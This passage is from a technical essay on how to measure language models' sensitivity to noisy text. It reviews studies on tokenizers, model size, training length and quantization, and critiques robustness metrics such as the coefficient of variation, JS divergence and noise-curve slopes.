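Two model families whose losses rise in parallel at low noise may diverge at higher noise. The average heights of boys and girls rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge, but nobody should conclude that a ceremony boys go through at 13 makes them taller. Likewise, an evaluator who tested GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 only at 5% random characters might have called them equally sensitive.

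The other problem is low statistical power. Suppose the groups were already diverging at a steady rate, just fast enough for the check to detect it half the time. If the final estimate is equally precise, it will show a significant effect half the time, rather than the nominal 5%, even when the treatment does nothing. Some economists therefore assume that the difference in trends is large unless there is strong evidence that it is small. An evaluator could likewise conclude that two families degrade alike only if the confidence interval for the change in their gap stays within, say, 0.1 nats of zero at every noise rate.

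The comparison with economics fails here because measurements from earlier periods give only indirect evidence about the effect of a later treatment, whereas every perturbation rate above zero is already a treatment. The noise curve therefore measures the effect directly, and extrapolation is needed only for rates outside the tested range.

### Eighteen language models and nine embedding models

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong tested whether many models follow one curve when each score is divided by the model's clean score. They used 18 language models from nine families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and nine sentence-embedding models, which map sentences with similar meanings to nearby vectors. They applied noise at 13 rates from 0 to 50%, with fewer rates for the two largest models. Word dropout deletes each word with probability p, and character noise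 replaces each character with probability p.

For the embedding models, the score S is how well the model's similarity ratings for pairs of sentences agree with human ratings. They fitted each model's scores with

$$\frac{S(p)}{S(0)}=A\,e^{-kp}+(1-A)$$

Here k is the decay rate, and 1 − A is the share of its score that a model keeps no matter how much noise is added. If A = 1 and k = 1.5, a model keeps 86% of its score at a 10% noise rate and 64% at 30%.

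They measured the disagreement between models in two ways that don't depend on this fit. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation across models divided by their mean, averaged over all rates above zero:

$$\mathrm{CV}=\operatorname*{mean}_{p>0}\;\frac{\mathrm{std}_m\,c_m(p)}{\left|\mathrm{mean}_m\,c_m(p)\right|}$$

where c_m(p) is model m's score as a share of its clean score. If three models keep 86%, 88% and 90% of their scores at some rate, the CV there is about 2%. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in responses to noise that depends on which model is responding, as opposed to which sentence it reads or where the noise falls. Tao and colleagues computed it sentence by sentence. With whole-test averages, the random variation from redrawing the noise shrinks as the test grows, so the ICC would have depended on the size of the test.

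| | Word dropout | Character noise |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, CV of the curves | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Language models, ICC | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| Embedding models, CV of the curves | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| Embedding models, ICC | 14% | 60% |
| Embedding models, CV of the decay rate k | 4.3% | 13.1% |

Under word dropout, the nine embedding models' decay rates all lie between 1.41 and 1.57. Under character noise they range from 5.68 to 8.70.

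The CV of the curves exaggerates this contrast, because steep curves spread apart more than shallow ones. If two models on exponential curves differ in decay rate by Δk, the ratio of the shares they keep is about 1 − pΔk, and the same percentage difference in k gives a larger Δk when k is large. The embedding models' curves vary more than six times as much under character noise as under word dropout, but their decay rates vary only three times as much.

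The fit is also less accurate for character noise. At a 10% rate, the fitted decay rates imply that the embedding models keep 42% to 57% of their scores, but the measured values are 51% to 63%. For word dropout, the fitted and measured values differ by one or two percentage points.

Similar training explains part of the agreement. Tao and colleagues tested eight encoders with six kinds of pretraining and found decay rates under word dropout ranging from 2.1 to 9.7. After identical training on pairs of related sentences, all eight rates were between 1.41 and 1.57. Under character noise, the same training reduced the coefficient of variation only from 29.7% to 13.0%.

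### Why character noise separates models

The study attributes the difference to tokenization. Editing one character changed between 2.7 and 3.7 tokens, while deleting a word changed between 1.0 and 1.7. Tokenizers split misspelled words differently, so the same typo gives models with different tokenizers different inputs.

Three experiments with embedding models support this account. Among models that share the MiniLM tokenizer, the CV under character noise fell from 14.2% to 5.6%. Tao and colleagues also kept the share of damaged characters fixed but grouped them into runs. Going from single characters to runs of 12 cut token edits from 0.73 to 0.36 per token and the CV from 14.3% to 5.6%. Finally, they gave the same training to CANINE, which reads text one character at a time, and to three models with ordinary tokenizers. At 10% character noise, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score and the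 others kept 49% to 55%. Under word dropout, all four kept 85% to 90%.

None of these experiments isolates the tokenizer. Models with the same tokenizer often share a network design, and CANINE differs from the others in more than how it splits text. Longer runs of damage also hit fewer words, which makes the curves shallower and brings them closer together, whatever causes their differences. Training models that differ only in their tokenizer would be a cleaner test.

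Language models from the same family, however, do not seem to degrade alike. The seven Qwen2.5 models share a tokenizer, but under 10% character noise their divergences vary as much as those of all 18 models, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 in both cases. For the 7-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning alone raised the divergence from 0.266 to 0.318.

Zhuo and colleagues tested fragmentation without noise by giving models clean math problems with every character as its own token. Fragmentation alone explained little of the damage that noise does to larger models. It lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy only from 94.1% to 91.4%, whereas inserting one invisible character after each letter lowered it to 43.4%. Fragmentation hurt small models more, cutting Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 58.9% to 24.0%.

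A single curve may not describe a whole family, because degradation can vary with model size. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three families in 12 languages, with typos in 10% of words. The smallest Gemma models lost 9.9% of their score and the largest lost 3.7%. The smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%, while the mid-sized ones lost 8.2%. Qwen therefore looks like the most robust family among small models and the least robust among large ones.

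### Did dividing by the clean score create the agreement?

Dividing each curve by its own starting value could make different models look alike. Tao and colleagues answer that the embedding models' clean scores differ little, from 0.80 to 0.88, and that the models agree under word dropout even before the division. They support the second claim with a table in which the models keep 87% to 89% of their clean scores at 10% dropout and 63% to 65% at 30%, but these percentages have already been divided by the clean scores. Without the division, the best and worst models could differ by as much as nine points at 10% dropout, instead of two.

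The study's conclusion still holds for these models. Their clean scores have a coefficient of variation (CV) of 2.8%. If the differences in clean scores are unrelated to the differences in degradation, scores under word dropout that are not divided by clean scores would have a CV of about 3.6%, still far below the 14.2% for character noise. This argument would not work for families whose clean scores differ widely. For them, the study's result would depend on the assumption that equally sensitive models lose equal fractions of their clean scores.

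The language models don't raise this problem, because the researchers compared each one with its own clean output, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With P and Q as the next-token probabilities after the clean and the noisy text, the formula is

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M_i=\tfrac12(P_i+Q_i)$$

Every model starts at a JS divergence of zero, so there is no difference in clean scores to subtract or divide by. They plotted 1 − JS and fitted the same exponential curve.

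The CV also depends on the choice of scale. Since JS can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, the plotted value, 1 − JS, never falls below 0.31, and adding a constant to a measure shrinks its CV. At 10% character noise, the CV across the 18 models is 13% for JS but 5% for 1 − JS. When Tao and colleagues divided each model's JS by the level at which it flattens out, the CVs became 5.7% for word dropout and 7.0% for character noise. The models still agree more under word dropout, but the ratio between the two CVs falls from 2.4 to 1.2. The flattening level is itself uncertain, since its fitted values, A, reach 0.75, which is above the maximum possible JS.

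### What divergence from clean output misses

A low divergence shows only that noise didn't change a model's predictions, not that they were right. The measure also favors models whose predictions on clean text were weak. Suppose that only two next tokens are possible and that, under noise, two models each give both tokens a probability of 0.5. If one model gave the right token 0.95 on clean text and the other gave it 0.6, their divergences are 0.142 and 0.005. Neither model can predict the token any more, but the one that was better on clean text looks almost 30 times as sensitive. This may be why instruction tuning raised Qwen2.5's divergence, if it made the model's predictions more confident.

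*Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) reports a case where the system whose translations changed less under noise lost more quality. The paper compares each system's translations of social media posts with its translations of hand-corrected versions of the same posts. From German to English, the two translations overlapped slightly more for the small OPUS system than for Tower, a much larger language model (75.4 against 74.6 on a word-overlap score). But noise lowered the estimated quality of OPUS's translations by 4.0 points and Tower's by 2.2.

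The measure also doesn't indicate how much accuracy a model will lose. Tao and colleagues averaged the curves of all but one language model and used the result to predict the remaining model's divergence, with an average error of 3.5%. That is about the error to expect from assigning the same curve to models with a CV of 4.8%, so the forecast describes a typical model and can't distinguish one family from another. They add that it doesn't guarantee anything about accuracy. On requests to a voice assistant, Ganesh and colleagues found that clean accuracy did not predict robustness to typos across 41 models. Swapping neighboring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average and never by more than 6.4, while typos had the largest and most variable effect, which fits the split between word and character noise.

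### Slopes in machine translation

Peters and Martins also measured how translation quality falls as noise rises. They compared four systems: OPUS models of 74 to 235 million parameters, each trained from scratch for one language pair; NLLB, a 3.3-billion-parameter system for 202 languages; Tower, with 7 billion parameters; and GPT-3.5. They damaged 10% to 100% of the words in a standard test set by swapping two letters, dropping one, doubling one or hitting a neighboring key. They scored each translation against a human reference and the undamaged source using COMET, an automatic quality measure.

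Writing Q(p) for the COMET score at rate p, they fitted a straight line to the change in score. Its slope is the number of points the system would lose if every word contained an error:

$$b=\frac{\sum_p p\,[Q(p)-Q(0)]}{\sum_p p^2}$$

The line has no intercept, because the change is zero on clean text by definition. The results for French to English were:

| System | Clean COMET | Swapped letters | Dropped letter | Doubled letter | Neighboring key |
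|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 89.21 | −66.0 | −50.7 | −33.0 | −66.1 |
| NLLB | 89.25 | −20.8 | −17.1 | −5.4 | −21.8 |
| Tower | 89.63 | −27.6 | −17.9 | −4.4 | −31.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.45 | −5.9 | −5.7 | −1.4 | −8.6 |

The clean scores are within half a point of each other, so the choice of scale hardly matters and the clean gap needs no correction. OPUS degrades two to eight times as fast as NLLB and Tower on every kind of typo. It also degraded fastest on every kind of typo in the other seven translation directions, but the order of NLLB and Tower depended on the direction. With swapped or dropped letters, Tower was more robust than NLLB when translating from English and less robust when translating into it.

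Size doesn't explain the differences. A 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB followed nearly the same curve as the larger one, while M2M, another multilingual system of about that size, did almost as badly as OPUS. Tokenization doesn't explain much either. Neighboring-key typos raised the number of tokens per English word from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5, but OPUS's slope from English to French on these typos was nine times as steep as GPT-3.5's.

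### When a summary beats a single point

A slope, an area or a threshold uses every measured noise rate, so it is less sensitive to random error in any one score and harder to choose in a way that favors one family. Each still relies on an assumption about the curve's shape.

Summarizing robustness with a slope assumes that the score changes linearly with the noise rate. The formula used for translation is a weighted average of the slopes from zero to each noise rate p, with weights proportional to p². If the ten rates are evenly spaced, almost two thirds of the weight goes to texts with errors in at least 80% of their words. Real text is much cleaner, with 7% to 9% of words needing correction in the social media posts that Peters and Martins used. With swapped letters, OPUS's slope for German-to-English translation was 15 times GPT-3.5's, but on real German posts its estimated quality fell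 only three times as far. For a deployer who knows the typical error rate, the score at that rate is more useful than the slope.

Measuring the area under a curve doesn't require the curve to be a straight line. Yadav and colleagues defined this area by multiplying the relative drop at each noise rate by the step between rates and summing the results. But the area depends on the bounds that the experimenter picks, and *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models* (2020), a study of image recognition, rejected areas for that reason. An area also hides where curves cross. Averaged over one to three inserted characters, DeepSeek-Chat scores 59% and Qwen3-235B 56%, although Qwen is ahead under the heaviest noise.

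The image researchers instead used a threshold, the noise level at which a fitted S-shaped curve falls to half of the clean accuracy. For an exponential curve that decays to zero, the threshold is ln 2 / k, which is a 46% noise rate for an embedding model with a k of 1.5. The threshold depends on a share of the clean score, so it again assumes that equal shares mean equal damage. It also fails on multiple-choice tests with a low clean score. A model that starts at 50% on four-option questions falls to 25% only when it is guessing at random.

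For curves that cross, *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) rescales the fitted curves to a common height and reports the share of the noise range over which one network is more robust than another. A share of 0.7 means that the networks switch order somewhere in the range, but it doesn't measure how much they differ on either side of the switch.

These summaries all work best when damage rises steadily with the noise rate, but accuracy sometimes recovers as the rate increases. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of small changes to French text, Gemma-3-27B's accuracy fell less under heavy keyboard typos than under light ones, even though its loss kept rising. Zhuo and colleagues saw a larger reversal when they inserted the letter "A" after every character. Inserting one "A" cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy to 3.2%, but inserting two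 did less harm, because the tokenizer had merged the single letters with their neighbors. The reversal disappeared when they forced the tokenizer to treat every character separately.

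## Controlled training: changing only the tokenizer, the size or the amount of training

Every adjustment for released models is based on the clean score, so two models with the same clean loss get the same correction even if their training text, tokenizers and designs differ. If typos then hurt one of them more, researchers can't tell from the scores which difference is responsible. They can find out by training models that differ in only one of these respects.

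Altıntaş and colleagues trained two models that were identical except that one used Qwen's tokenizer and the other used Llama's. Altered wording cut the accuracy of both by 26%. On the same questions, it cut the accuracy of the released Qwen3-8B by 11% on average and that of Llama-3.1-8B by 19%, although their clean accuracies were close (0.87 and 0.89). The controlled result suggests that the tokenizers don't explain the difference between the released models.

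### Fourteen models, fourteen tokenizers

All 14 models use the Llama-3.2-1B design, with about a billion parameters each outside the vocabulary tables. Each trained for 100,000 steps on about 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English and the rest Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. To match the random starting weights despite the different vocabularies, the researchers merged all 14 vocabularies into one list, drew one random vector for each entry, and gave each model the vectors for its own tokens. Any token shared by two models therefore starts with the same vector in both.

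The test consists of 40 simple multiple-choice questions, such as "The capital of France is", translated into all five languages, plus small sets of math and science questions. Native speakers altered the questions with typos, missing accents, dialect spellings, decorative letters and other changes that people make in practice. The score is the relative drop, averaged over 11 categories of alteration.

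The table lists nine of the 14 models by tokenizer. TokenMonster has 32,000 tokens built from English text, ByT5 reads single bytes, and the others come from released model families. The last column, clean accuracy multiplied by the share that remained, is approximate because the published averages weight languages and categories differently.

| Tokenizer | Training text (GB) | Clean accuracy | Relative drop | Accuracy on altered questions |
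|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 216 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| ByT5 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Comma | 279 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| XGLM | 477 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 | 264 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2 | 452 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2 | 471 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-3 | 411 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Tekken | 437 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

TokenMonster has the smallest drop in relative terms, points and log-odds, and Tekken has the largest relative drop. But on altered questions all 14 models score between about 0.62 and 0.67, with TokenMonster in the lower half, so much of the reason for its small drop is its low clean accuracy. Across the 14 models, those with higher clean accuracy generally had larger relative drops (correlation 0.81, or 0.56 without TokenMonster).

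Most of the differences between tokenizers are also about as large as the differences between repeated runs. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama-tokenizer model from three sets of random starting weights and got average drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. Nine of the 14 tokenizers fall in that range, while TokenMonster, at 0.17, is well outside it. The study's significance tests treat the trained models as fixed, so they don't account for variation between runs.

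This design shows a tokenizer's effect much more clearly when the effect is large. XGLM's tokenizer converts decorative letters, such as circled or superscript ones, into ordinary letters before splitting the text. On questions written with such letters, the XGLM model lost 11% of its accuracy, while the other 13 models lost between 51% and 61%. XGLM's good average comes from that category. On the other ten categories, the XGLM and Llama tokenizers have the same average drop, 0.23. However, a model with XGLM's tokenizer can't reproduce the decorative letters.

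TokenMonster may benefit from something similar, because it represents a word in nearly the same way with or without a capital letter or a space in front. Capitalized questions did not lower its model's accuracy, while the other models lost between 5% and 32%. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistent representation explains the model's robustness in general, but they can't test this with these models. Off-the-shelf tokenizers differ in vocabulary size, algorithm, training text and treatment of capitals all at once, so the experiment measures the combined effect of these differences.

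### Equal tokens, unequal text

The 14 models trained on the same number of tokens but different amounts of text. Training covered 100 GB with ByT5, which uses one token per byte, and 471 GB with the Gemma-2 tokenizer, which averages about 4.5 bytes per token. Altıntaş and colleagues considered this the smaller problem, because equal text would have meant training some models for many more steps than others.

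To check this choice, they retrained four models on the same documents, in the same order, as the Llama-tokenizer model. Comma's tokenizer produced 62% more tokens than Llama's for the same text. The average drops changed as follows.

| Tokenizer | Equal tokens | Equal text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Qwen-3 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Comma | 0.22 | 0.24 |

No drop changed by more than 0.03, which is how much the results varied between random starts. The researchers conclude that the amount of text doesn't explain robustness, which seems right for these four tokenizers. But the check leaves out the two models for which it matters most. To read as much text as the Llama-tokenizer model, the TokenMonster model would have to train about twice as long and the ByT5 model four and a half times as long.

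Retraining also changed clean accuracy. The Qwen-3 model's accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81, even though it trained on slightly more tokens the second time. Clean scores on this benchmark can evidently shift by several points for reasons unrelated to the tokenizer, and each shift also changes the relative drop.

Changing the tokenizer also changes the parameter count and how much text fits in the context window. Llama-3.2-1B represents each token with 2,048 numbers, and these models have separate input and output embedding tables. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens therefore adds about a billion parameters, as many as the rest of the model, while ByT5's 259 tokens add about a million. A window of 4,096 tokens holds roughly 18,000 bytes of text with Gemma-2's tokenizer and 4,096 bytes with ByT5's.

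No single budget equalizes all of these, and the choice of budget can change the result. *Byte Language Models* trained byte and subword models from scratch at many sizes. The byte models had lower loss in bits per byte when the numbers of parameters were equal, but the subword models had lower loss when training computation was equal, because a byte model takes about four times as many steps to read the same text. The paper did not test noisy text, but a comparison of robustness would require the same choice of budget.

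### Questions chosen because models answered them

Altıntaş and colleagues wanted questions that the models could answer before any alteration, so that every new mistake would be due to the alteration. They tested candidate questions on the 14 models and kept those that more than 70% of the models answered correctly.

This inflates the measured drops through regression to the mean. Suppose each model has a 75% chance of answering any harmless wording of a question correctly, and the benchmark keeps a question if at least ten of the 14 models get its original wording right. The models' average accuracy is then 80% on the original wordings of the kept questions, but 75% on new, equally harmless wordings of them. The benchmark would show a relative drop of about 7% even though the new wordings are no harder.

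The selection may also favor tokenizers that are unlike the rest. It drops questions that only the TokenMonster model answers correctly and keeps questions that only the TokenMonster model gets wrong. A model that often disagrees with the majority will therefore have a lower clean score than it would on a neutral set of questions, so its score has less room to fall when the questions are altered. The TokenMonster and ByT5 models have the lowest clean scores of the 14. On non-English questions with altered word forms, the TokenMonster model scored 7% higher than on the clean versions. A good tokenizer could reduce the drop to zero, but a gain suggests that the clean score was too low.

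With 40 questions per language, a change in one answer on the clean questions can shift the relative drop by about 0.02. Using more questions would reduce this error, and choosing the questions with one set of models and testing other models would remove the selection bias.

### An older experiment: ByT5 against mT5

The ByT5 tokenizer comes from an earlier attempt at a controlled comparison. In *ByT5*, Xue, Barua and colleagues at Google (2021) built a byte-level version of their multilingual model mT5, keeping as much as possible unchanged. They matched the two models' total parameter counts and tested both on text with artificial noise. In one task, the models were fine-tuned on clean English examples and then had to judge, in many languages, whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives accuracy for the 1.23-billion-parameter versions.

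| Text | mT5 | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.1 | 79.7 |
| 10% of characters dropped | 62.8 | 68.3 |
| 20% of characters repeated | 68.8 | 73.8 |
| Capitals with spaces between letters | 46.7 | 55.3 |
| All capitals | 73.0 | 78.0 |
| Random capitals | 61.9 | 73.8 |

ByT5 scored lower than mT5 on clean text but higher under all five kinds of noise, so the interval between its clean and noisy scores always lies inside mT5's. By the containment rule, ByT5 is less sensitive on every scale. It was trained on about a quarter as much text as mT5.

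It is less certain what caused the difference in robustness, because ByT5 differs from mT5 in more than reading bytes. The vocabulary tables take up 42% of mT5's parameters and almost none of ByT5's, so ByT5 has wider layers. Xue and colleagues also gave ByT5 36 layers for reading the input and 12 for writing the output, while mT5 has 24 of each, and trained it to fill in longer gaps. They trained variants to measure what each choice contributed, including an mT5 with the same 36 and 12 layers, but reported only their scores on clean text.

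In the more tightly controlled experiment by Altıntaş and colleagues, the byte tokenizer gave little advantage. The model with ByT5's tokenizer lost 14% under English noise, against an average of 15% for all 14 models, and 18% under noise in other languages, against 21%. It lost slightly more than average when the letters had spaces between them. The two experiments used different tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the later one makes it more likely that part of ByT5's advantage in 2021 came from its design or from the fine-tuning.

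### Changing only the size

Altıntaş and colleagues also trained the Llama-tokenizer model with 300 million and 7 billion parameters. The larger models had higher clean accuracy but about the same relative drop, and the researchers concluded that robustness depends mainly on the tokenizer. That conclusion is less certain when the same averages are converted to other scales.

| | 300M | 1B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
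| Clean accuracy | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy on altered questions (approximate) | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Relative drop | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Chance-corrected drop | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Drop in points | 20 | 23 | 20 |
| Drop in log-odds | 0.95 | 1.31 | 1.62 |

The largest model looks the least sensitive after a correction for guessing and the most sensitive in log-odds. If the models were trained to differ only in size, then size caused the differences between them, apart from random variation between runs. But size also caused the gap in their clean performance, so controlled training can't remove that gap, and the evaluator still has to choose a scale for measuring sensitivity.

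Size seems to help most against noise. The drop for noisy text in languages other than English was 0.26 at 300 million parameters, 0.24 at 1 billion and 0.14 at 7 billion. The drop at 7 billion is far below the range of 0.24 to 0.29 across three random starts at 1 billion. For English noise, the drops were 0.20, 0.15 and 0.09. The two larger models answered all 40 clean English questions correctly, so the choice of scale should not affect the comparison between them. But the table of random starts lists a drop of 0.09, not 0.15, for the same 1-billion-parameter model, so the English gain from 1 to 7 billion may not be real.

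Results are more erratic under deliberate attacks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used the Pythia models, which differ only in size. They fine-tuned ten sizes to classify text, for example as spam or not, and attacked them by adding ten tokens chosen using the model's gradients. They measured the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, which equals the relative drop in accuracy if the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

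On movie reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Clean accuracy on spam was 98% for the smallest model and 99% for the largest, so the choice of scale for measuring robustness can't explain that result. When the task was to compare word lengths, model size made no visible difference.

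Howe and colleagues counted only the answers that were right beforehand, so that a lack of skill wouldn't look like a lack of robustness. This also means that each model faces a different set of questions. A stronger model's set includes harder questions that it may have only just got right, and those answers are easy to overturn. The problem is small on spam, where nearly every answer was right, and larger on a task such as judging which of two replies is more helpful, where clean accuracy was only 61% for both the smallest and the largest Pythia model.

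An earlier study, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, July 2024), suggests why the curves are so uneven. It repeated the fine-tuning from different checkpoints saved during the last 10% of Pythia's training, and the choice of checkpoint changed the attack's success rate at least as much as a tenfold change in size did. With only one trained model per size, this variation can easily hide a trend across sizes.

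### Changing only the amount of training

The best evidence on training length comes from perturbing the model's weights instead of the text. Developers often shrink a finished model by quantization, which rounds each weight from 16 bits to four or fewer. The clean loss is then the loss with 16-bit weights, and the perturbed loss is the loss with rounded weights.

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) measured both for six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 checkpoints each. If D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and b the number of bits, the rise in loss was approximately

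$$\Delta = 0.017\,\frac{D^{0.525}}{N^{0.226}\,b^{5.50}}$$

Doubling the amount of training raises the damage by 44%, and making the model ten times larger lowers it by 41%. The paper also fits a formula for the clean loss. Together, the two formulas imply these losses, in nats per token, for rounding to three bits.

| Model | Training tokens | Clean loss | Rise | Loss after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
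| 1 billion parameters | 21 billion | 3.28 | 0.10 | 3.38 |
| 1 billion parameters | 206 billion | 3.05 | 0.33 | 3.38 |
| 12 billion parameters | 18 billion | 3.05 | 0.05 | 3.10 |
| 12 billion parameters | 206 billion | 2.74 | 0.19 | 2.92 |

Ten times as much training lowers the smaller model's clean loss by 0.23 nats but increases the damage from rounding by the same amount, so the rounded model's loss doesn't change. The formula is only a fit. The measured damage to the 12-billion-parameter model was negligible up to about 100 billion tokens, so the formula probably overstates the damage early in training and understates the true contrast.

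Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found the same pattern in smaller models that they trained themselves, with 30 to 220 million parameters and up to 26 billion tokens. Once a model has had enough training, further training makes its quantized loss worse. They suggest that longer training packs more information into each weight, so rounding destroys more of it. In their fit, the damage depends roughly on the number of tokens per parameter, so doubling both size and training would leave it unchanged. In the Pythia fit, the damage also rises with training and falls with size, but doubling both raises it by 23%.

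These results undermine the additivity assumption, and a change of scale can't repair it. The models in the second and third rows of the table have the same clean loss, design, tokenizer and training text, but rounding adds six times as much loss to one as to the other. Any correction based on clean loss would treat the two models identically, whether it subtracts, divides or uses a fitted curve.

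A regression needs the slope of perturbed loss on clean loss, and that slope also depends on why the clean losses differ. It is about 0 between the two 1-billion-parameter models, which differ only in training, and about 1.4 between the two models trained on 206 billion tokens, which differ only in size. Subtracting the clean gap assumes a slope of 1, which is wrong in both cases. For image classifiers, Miller, Taori and colleagues found that size and training time moved models along the same line.

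Neither quantization study tested noise in the text, and typos may behave differently because a model that has trained longer has also read more of them. But if text noise behaves like rounding, longer training alone would make a family look more sensitive. This would affect the comparison of GPT-2 with Qwen2.5, which trained on well over a thousand times as much text. The trend across GPT-2's four sizes predicted part of the difference between those families, but it could not correct for the effect of longer training.

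### Matching checkpoints on clean loss

As in the memory experiments, starting from equal clean scores makes the verdict independent of the scale. An evaluator can arrange this with an earlier checkpoint of the stronger family if its checkpoints are public, as Pythia's are. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect clean passages that neither family trained on, and measure loss per byte if the tokenizers differ.
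2. Score the stronger family's checkpoints on half of the passages, and find those whose clean loss is closest to the weaker family's final clean loss.
3. Corrupt the other half, then score the weaker model and several of the nearest checkpoints on both versions.
4. Average the results of those checkpoints, or interpolate between them to get an exact match.

Using separate halves avoids choosing a checkpoint because of a lucky clean score. Using several checkpoints helps because checkpoints from the same stage of training can differ a good deal in robustness, as Howe and colleagues found.

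Matching models by loss means comparing models that have trained for different lengths of time. In the quantization table, the 12-billion-parameter model reaches the smaller model's final loss after 18 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the smaller model's training. At that point, rounding does 6.3 times as much damage to the smaller model as to the larger one. When both have trained on 206 billion tokens, the ratio is 1.8. Most of the difference in the matched comparison therefore comes from the larger model's short training, and the fully trained larger model is much more fragile than the comparison suggests.

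An evaluator could instead match the weaker family's clean loss with a smaller, fully trained model from the stronger family. If text noise behaves like rounding, the smaller model would make the stronger family look less robust than its finished full-size model, while an early checkpoint would make it look more robust. Running both comparisons would therefore give a range for the finished full-size model's sensitivity. If the stronger family is more sensitive even with the early checkpoint, or less sensitive even with the smaller model, neither the shorter training nor the smaller size can explain the result.
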